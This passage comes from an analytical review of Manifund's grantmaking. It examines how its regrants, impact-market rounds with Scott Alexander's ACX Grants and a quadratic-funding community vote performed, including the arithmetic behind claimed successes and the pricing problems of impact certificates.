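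A bigger problem is that the calculation measures fundraising, since the $160 million is what Coefficient Giving will spend on Resolution, not the good Resolution has done. A large grant suggests that an experienced funder thinks highly of the team, but this opinion is not entirely independent of the regrantors'. Hoogland was "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support helped Timaeus win later grants, and Manifund says its regrantors' published reasons were useful evidence for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The research is better evidence. Richardson reported in 2025 that Timaeus had published many papers and shown that its approach was worth pursuing, though he admitted he was not well placed to judge the theory.

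The calculation also doesn't account for what would have happened without the regrants. The team wrote in its original Manifund application that it had no other funding but had already sent similar requests to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another funder, Lightspeed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund paid out within months. Richardson thought the team would probably have got that money anyway, and valued the regrants for the earlier start and the added security. Hoogland agrees that the regrants let the work begin months sooner.

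Those months are a real benefit, but Manifund's method doesn't count them. It treats all of 2023 as one round, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund's later $455,000 also grew 53-fold, to about $24 million. A slower funder that takes applications did as well per dollar as the regrantors, so the figure cannot show that fast grants by individuals are better.

The Timaeus example also doesn't describe a typical regrant. Manifund replies that giving, like venture capital, depends on a few big successes, which can therefore prove the programme's value. One success can make up for many failures. But Manifund picked Timaeus out of 201 projects after learning how they had turned out, and almost any funder with that many projects could find an impressive one. A fairer test would follow every 2023 grant and compare the whole set with another funder's grants from the same year. People who replied to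 Manifund on the EA Forum discussed how large funders might repay early ones, but nobody questioned the arithmetic.

### Smaller hits and poor fits

A grant of $7,200 is stronger evidence for individual judgement. In October 2023 Becker learned that Robert Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, had ideas for experiments but was unsure whether to ask for support. Becker paid for five weeks of Long's time, which Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and, according to Manifund, carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluation of a frontier model, Claude Opus 4. Long might have done this without the grant, but a committee that waits for applications would not have had one from him to consider.

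Becker called this by far his best grant. He said his returns fell steeply after about his first $10,000, though his later grants were still worthwhile. Beyond that, he wrote, donors were betting on his taste rather than his private information. Chen thought most of the small regrantors could use $200,000 to $500,000 a year well. Manifund claims in its 2026 appeal that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. Becker's experience supports the idea, but his returns fell well before $100,000.

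Hendrycks's $190,000 grant for the WMDP benchmark shows that a large grant by one person can also work. The recipients paid consultants to help write roughly 3,600 questions on hazardous knowledge, and researchers who try to remove such knowledge from AI models now use the benchmark as a standard test. Hendrycks knew this field well, so his judgement was worth more than a generalist's.

Richardson's review named three poor fits, all grants of $100,000 or more, including Hendrycks's $250,000 for his own organisation's publication and Aschenbrenner's $200,000 for Epoch AI to pilot a benchmark whose details were confidential. Richardson worried that the Epoch project might speed up AI development, and noted that Epoch already had major funders. Aschenbrenner's public explanation on Manifund is brief. His main reservation about the project itself was that a pilot might not work, and he set the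 amount after reading a confidential budget. Manifund offers outside scrutiny as a safeguard in place of a committee, but outsiders could hardly check this decision.

The third was Gleave's $100,000 for SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. Richardson feared it was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders. Gleave defended the grant because SaferAI was one of very few such groups with any influence in the EU, and it could not take Open Philanthropy's money.

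Chen saw a pattern in these cases, in which a single, extremely busy regrantor gave a large sum to an established organisation. He did not think the grants were bad, only that other funders or direct donors could have made them. The review therefore identifies grants that made poor use of regranting, not grants that failed. Manifund has yet to publish a comparable account of failed projects, which donors would need to judge its successes.

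### When several regrantors agree

Richardson would have been happier about the Epoch grant if several regrantors had backed it, as they did Timaeus. But extra backers are much weaker evidence that a grant is good when some of them are following an earlier backer's endorsement, as happened with Timaeus. In February 2026 five regrantors gave to Forethought, which Nanda had invited to apply, and in March four gave $10,000 each to Transluce, a group working on the oversight of AI. Regrantors can see one another's decisions and reasons, so the later backers of these two groups may also have been following the earlier ones.

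Averaging several opinions reduces only the errors that people do not share. If four judges make equally large errors, their average has half the typical error of one judge when the errors are unrelated, but only about 8 per cent less error when the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

Regrantors who dislike a project can criticise it in a comment, but otherwise they don't fund it. On a committee, one member's low score pulls a project's average down, whereas a Manifund project with one keen backer still gets that backer's money even if twenty other regrantors silently doubt it. Readers who see that a project has four supporters therefore can't tell how many other regrantors looked at it and decided against it.

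Manifund could get a second opinion without setting up a committee. For grants of $100,000 or more, it could ask another regrantor for a written view before the first regrantor's reasons became public. In the 2025 round, it would have needed four extra opinions in fifteen months.

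## Have impact markets and public votes chosen projects well?

In an impact market, investors provide the second opinions, and they lose money if they are wrong. Manifund has run five impact market rounds. In the two that Scott Alexander sponsored, investors put in a total of about $83,000, which is less than one regrantor's budget in 2025.

### The forecasting round of 2023

Alexander offered between $20,000 and $40,000 for successful forecasting projects. Manifund lists 29 entries, and investors put $33,220 into 18 of them. Six months later, the judges valued the work at $21,125. Alexander and Austin Chen paid extra for two favourites, which raised the total to $31,125. Even with this extra money, only three of the 18 projects made their investors a profit.

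The investors lost more than these totals suggest, because founders who had kept shares took part of the payout. At the prices investors paid, the 18 projects were worth about $45,000 in total, so payouts had to reach roughly that much for investors to break even as a group. Alexander had told them in advance that he would not pay more than $40,000. Either they were overconfident or, as Alexander half-jokingly suggested, some of them were making donations.

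Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. The market's mechanics had worked, some of the projects were good, and nobody had found a loophole or complained of being cheated. But he and Chen disagreed with many of the investors' choices. Alexander called this "pretty damning" because the market was meant to find projects that the final funders would value. The best-funded project, for example, spent $8,000 subsidising bets on the prediction market Polymarket, and the judges could not see what this added to the many bets already there.

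In his other example, nobody backed the Base Rate Times, a news site built around prediction markets, although the judges later valued it at $6,000. The investors were right to refuse, because the founder had asked for a valuation of $20,000 and anyone who bought at that price would have lost 70 per cent. The problem was that a founder with no experience of such prices had been asked to set a minimum, which an ordinary grant would have avoided. The organisers were interested in a commenter's suggestion that every founder sell a fixed share, perhaps 75 per cent, and let bidders set the price.

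Chen gave the round 6 out of 10. He noted that a relative of the founder had supplied $7,400 of the Polymarket money, which made it more like a founder keeping shares than an outsider backing the project. Without that money, investors had spent about $26,000 on work worth $21,000 to $31,000, which seemed reasonable to him. The correction is fair, but he subtracted the relative's money from the cost without subtracting the Polymarket project from the value. He still concluded that an organisation that selects early projects carefully, as the startup investor Y Combinator does, might do better than an open market.

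The round's one standout success also shows how hard it was to value results after only six months. Benjamin Cosman paid $300 for all the shares in Max Morawski's plan to teach rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland, and got $7,500 back. Morawski had expected about ten students but attracted 60. Alexander's valuation depended on guesses about how many of them would later give money or take up useful careers. One commenter called it parody for a panel of rationalists to value talking about rationalism so highly without waiting for the outcome. Alexander replied that 60 students was far more than he would have predicted, and that a trial meant to teach the organisers something quickly could not wait to see how the students' careers turned out.

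The judges struggled to value Devansh Mehta's impact market for journalism in India because it was unfinished. One judge valued it at $50,000, but the median was $1,000. Alexander felt that the round had failed the idea of impact markets here, since the judges were once again predicting whether an odd, ambitious project would work. He offered to let the certificate holders sell later instead, for between $0 and $10,000.

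### The leftovers of ACX Grants

For the 2024 round of ACX Grants, Alexander and his advisers picked the projects they wanted and offered the rest a place on an impact market. They gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects, according to Manifund, while investors put about $50,000 into 12 others. Most of the more than 50 proposals on sale failed to reach their minimum funding. Cameron Jones's *Run a public online Turing Test with a variety of models* reached its minimum but went ahead with only $1,999 of the $5,000 sought, at a valuation of $4,000.

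Halfway through, Manifund saw that few people were investing and recruited volunteers to invest $500 each of a donor's money. It accepted 24 of 26 applicants within about a week, and the donor, Anton Makiievskyi, gave one of them an extra $5,000 to invest after reading that volunteer's comments. If all $17,000 went to projects that reached their minimum, volunteers with none of their own money at stake invested about a third of the money in the market.

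Manifund called the volunteer scheme a huge success, and it did succeed in getting people to study proposals. The volunteers wrote detailed comments and talked to founders. But the theory of impact markets depends on investors risking their own money, and a volunteer who picked badly lost only the chance to direct more of Makiievskyi's money.

The comparison with the direct grants is not quite fair to the market, because Alexander had already picked the obviously good projects. The remaining projects were harder to judge and ranged from chicken welfare to small businesses for migrants.

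Manifund's three other rounds did no better at attracting investors. The Manifold Community Fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects, but the best of them had received no money up front, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well. An essay contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk attracted no investors, and an earlier round tied to Open Philanthropy's contest on AI included none of the winning essays.

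### Did the retroactive funders pay?

Investors in the 2024 round expected a decision after about a year. Five retroactive funders had agreed to take part: the next round of ACX Grants, the Animal Welfare Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In *apply for an acx grant 2025* (2025), Alexander joked that he had forgotten about the certificates until Chen reminded him, and he gave holders a form for requesting payment.

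Alexander was also unsure how much to pay for finished projects. The funders had promised to judge them by the standard they used for new applications, but he called this "meaningless/underspecified" in *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, because only a finished project has a record. He considered asking his evaluators what the results were worth, or somehow tricking them into thinking that a finished project was a new application.

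In October 2025, about 19 months after Manifund's largest impact market opened, he announced 42 new grants in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) and added that he had not yet got to the certificates. Neither he nor the other four funders appear to have announced a payout since. They may have paid some holders privately, but without public prices nobody can tell whether the investors chose well.

The delay is also likely to make the next round harder to fill, because investors can accept the risk that a project will fail much more easily than the risk that it will succeed and the buyer won't follow through.

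### Why so few people invested

Even without the delay, buying a certificate in 2024 was an unattractive investment. Most of the funders specialised, so a typical project had only one or two plausible buyers. Manifold Markets had looked for buyers outside the usual EA areas, in fields such as biology and social science, in its *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders*, but EA projects already knew all four funders that joined Alexander. Together the five gave away between $5 million and $33 million a year, and certificates had to compete with new applications for that money. Alexander also said he would not buy a certificate he valued at less than half its starting price, so investors in a modestly successful project could receive nothing.

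An investor also had to be right in disagreeing with Alexander, who had seen these proposals and declined to fund them, though sometimes because he felt unqualified to judge. Commenting on *invest in acx grants projects*, a forum user called Jason asked what anyone gained from guessing how grantmakers would see a project in a year if they would know little more by then. Manifund replied that enough would become clear within twelve months for many of the projects. That was plausible for a public Turing test, since people could see whether it had taken place, but much less so for research whose value might take a decade to show.

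The rules also put people off. Both founders and volunteers found the auction and valuations confusing. Manifund had already tried dropping the auction for the Manifold Community Fund and letting founders set their own price, but that seemed to confuse people more.

The reward for investors was another problem. In 2023 accredited investors could keep their winnings, but one commenter on the results calculated that a person taxed at 50 per cent could roughly double the value of their money by giving it to charity instead. The 2024 design made each purchase tax-deductible but required any profit to stay in charity, so people who wanted to make money had no reason to take part. Those who wanted to do good could have made an ordinary donation without having to learn about valuations, and some of the volunteers disliked being asked to seek a profit.

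### Who keeps the surplus?

Even an active impact market might be a bad deal for the funders who buy the results. One critic on the EA Forum gave the example of a project that costs $1 and is worth $10 to a funder. With an ordinary grant, the funder spends $1 and has $9 left for other work. In an impact market, an investor pays the $1 and later sells the result to the funder for $10.

The size of the loss depends on how the funder sets the price. Suppose ten projects cost $1,000 each, half of them succeed, and each success is worth $10,000 to the funder:

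| How the funder pays | Funder spends | Value of the successes | Investors' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants in advance | $10,000 | $50,000 | No investors |
| Full value of each success | $50,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost divided by chance of success | $10,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

The critic who suggested the last rule later withdrew it. The rule seems to solve the problem, since it pays $2,000 for each success and leaves the funder as well off as before, but it requires the funder to estimate how likely each project had been to succeed, a task the market was supposed to take over. It also sets the wrong price when the funder's estimate is poor. If a project cost $10 and the funder had given it a 1 per cent chance, the rule sets the price at $1,000, even if success is worth only $100.

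Rachel Weinberg replied that a funder with accurate forecasts would spend no more than it does on grants, because it would pay nothing for the many projects that fail. This shows that the funder would not overpay, but a funder that pays exactly what the work is worth still gets no surplus. One of the volunteer investors gave a better reply. Alexander had first pick of the proposals, so an investor could profit only from projects he had wrongly rejected, and he might have got nothing from those without the investor. The profit also stays in charity, although somebody else decides where it goes.

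So far the problem has mostly been the reverse, since in 2023 investors spent more on the projects than Alexander and Chen paid for the results. The exception was Morawski's course, for which Alexander paid $7,500 when a $300 grant would have been enough. He could still think it a bargain, since he roughly estimated at one point that the course was worth $100,000. The objection would matter more in a market with skilled investors, such as the one Manifund hoped to build.

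More basically, the critic was right that the pricing rule was never clear. The thread showed that nobody knew which rule the funders would follow, and the critic feared that investors would feel misled. Alexander confirmed the ambiguity in 2025, when he admitted that the promised standard was underspecified.

### Gambles that cannot lose more than the stake

A certificate's value cannot fall below zero, even if the project does serious damage. For example, an investor might pay $20,000 for a project that is equally likely to do $100,000 worth of good or $200,000 worth of harm. On average, the project does $50,000 worth of harm. But if a retroactive funder pays full value for the good outcome and nothing for the bad one, the certificate is worth $50,000 on average, and the investor expects a $30,000 profit.

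In *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, Alexander relied on two measures to deal with this: screening projects before they went on sale and asking the final funders not to reward risky ones. Both should help, but they bring back much of the work the market was meant to save, because screeners have to spot dangers in advance and funders have to work out how badly a successful project might have gone.

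Letting people bet against a project would give sceptics a reason to express their doubts. The Manifold Community Fund had automated trading but no way to bet against projects, and Manifund thought this might be why every price there was too high. Such bets would still not fully solve the problem. Prices cannot go below zero, so a disastrous project would be priced the same as a useless one.

Manifund has sold certificates for projects such as podcasts, student tournaments and a betting calculator, none of which could do much harm. Investors in the later rounds also cannot spend their profits on themselves, which weakens the incentive to fund risky projects. But that incentive would be a good reason not to use an impact market for research on dangerous pathogens or more capable AI systems.

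### Chen's verdict and the case for ordinary companies

By 2026 Chen had concluded that the plan to prove impact markets through small tests "didn't pan out". In *What happened to impact markets?*, he explained that small rounds weren't worth the complication, because few people can judge early projects well and coordinating them is expensive. He had offered a session on impact markets at a conference that Paul Christiano and Alexander attended, but nobody signed up. Chen still thinks impact markets are the best known way to coordinate charity on a large scale, and he hopes AI will make unusual assets cheaper to price. He plans to start again with demonstrations using play money.

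For now he would prefer founders to set up ordinary companies. Small charitable funders could buy real shares, as Jueyan Zhang's fund AISTOF already does. A large funder such as Coefficient Giving could pay the company a prize for good work, or invest later at a higher price, letting the early backers sell. Company law already settles who owns what, so nobody would have to learn a new instrument. Alexander has moved in the same direction. He planned to replace some of the 2025 ACX Grants with agreements that give the programme a claim on a company's future shares, because some earlier grantees had become valuable companies.

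This would remove much of the confusion, but it wouldn't supply the missing buyers. A company that makes something customers want can repay its investors from sales, but one that produces free safety research still needs a large funder to pay for the benefit to others, and investors would again have to guess whether one would pay.

A commenter on Chen's post objected that most of the work funded this way would have happened anyway, and that the incentive is weak when people can't be sure of payment. The commenter suggested narrower markets, extra money for the best grantees, or generous payment for work already done. Chen liked all three suggestions but did not answer the first objection. Manifund's rounds partly support that objection, since the founder of the Base Rate Times paid for it himself and the best Community Fund projects went ahead without investors. The 12 projects in the 2024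 market are more likely to have needed the money, because Alexander had already declined to fund them.

### From the judges' tastes to a public vote

Critics of the 2023 round also complained that investors had really been betting on what Alexander and his friends would like. One commenter proposed that the judges publish a first impression of every project, which might have saved the $8,000 spent on Polymarket. Alexander replied that publishing first impressions of 500 applications would take longer than judging them the usual way. He hoped instead for a market with so many buyers, in the extreme case the whole population, that no one person's taste would matter.

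In 2024, Manifund ran EA Community Choice, a $200,000 round that let people choose projects in advance instead of rewarding results. Participants directed half of the money, with up to $800 each to give away, and quadratic funding divided the other half.

That rule limits the power of a single rich donor, but it also rewards people for coordinating. Suppose two project leaders have $800 each. If each gives it all to their own project, both projects have a total of $800 under the formula. If each gives $400 to both projects, each project still receives $800, but its total under the formula doubles to $1,600, which also doubles its claim on the matching money relative to other projects.

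False accounts would have an even larger effect. Ten accounts giving $100 each would produce a total of $10,000, while one honest participant giving the maximum of $800 would produce $800. Manifund gave larger allowances to people with a record in the movement, which reduced what a new account could spend but not the bonus for having many donors. Participants could also support their own projects if they disclosed the connection. If a project had ten gifts of $10, an $800 gift from its founder would raise the total from $1,000 to about $3,600. These weaknesses in the rule are not evidence that anyone exploited it.

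Manifund lists 79 projects in the round, so an even split would have given each about $2,500. It appears not to have reported how the projects turned out, so there is no way to compare the voters' choices with a grantmaker's. Popularity was still a more sensible guide here than it would be for technical research. Manifund had asked people to reward projects that had already helped them, and people who attend a local group know better than a distant funder whether it is useful. Voters are less able to judge projects that benefit strangers, and new projects have no users yet to vote for them.

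Elsewhere on the site, the public has had little power to distort funding. In 2023, about 40 people gave $95,000 through the open call, less than a twentieth of what Manifund sent to projects that year. In 2024, a plan for drones that kill mosquitoes went viral on Twitter and drew a burst of small donations, but Alexander had already chosen it for a direct grant. Manifund wished one of its certificates had caught on in the same way. People volunteered quickly when Makiievskyi offered them $500 to invest, so Manifund seems to lack people willing to fund projects more than people willing to choose them.
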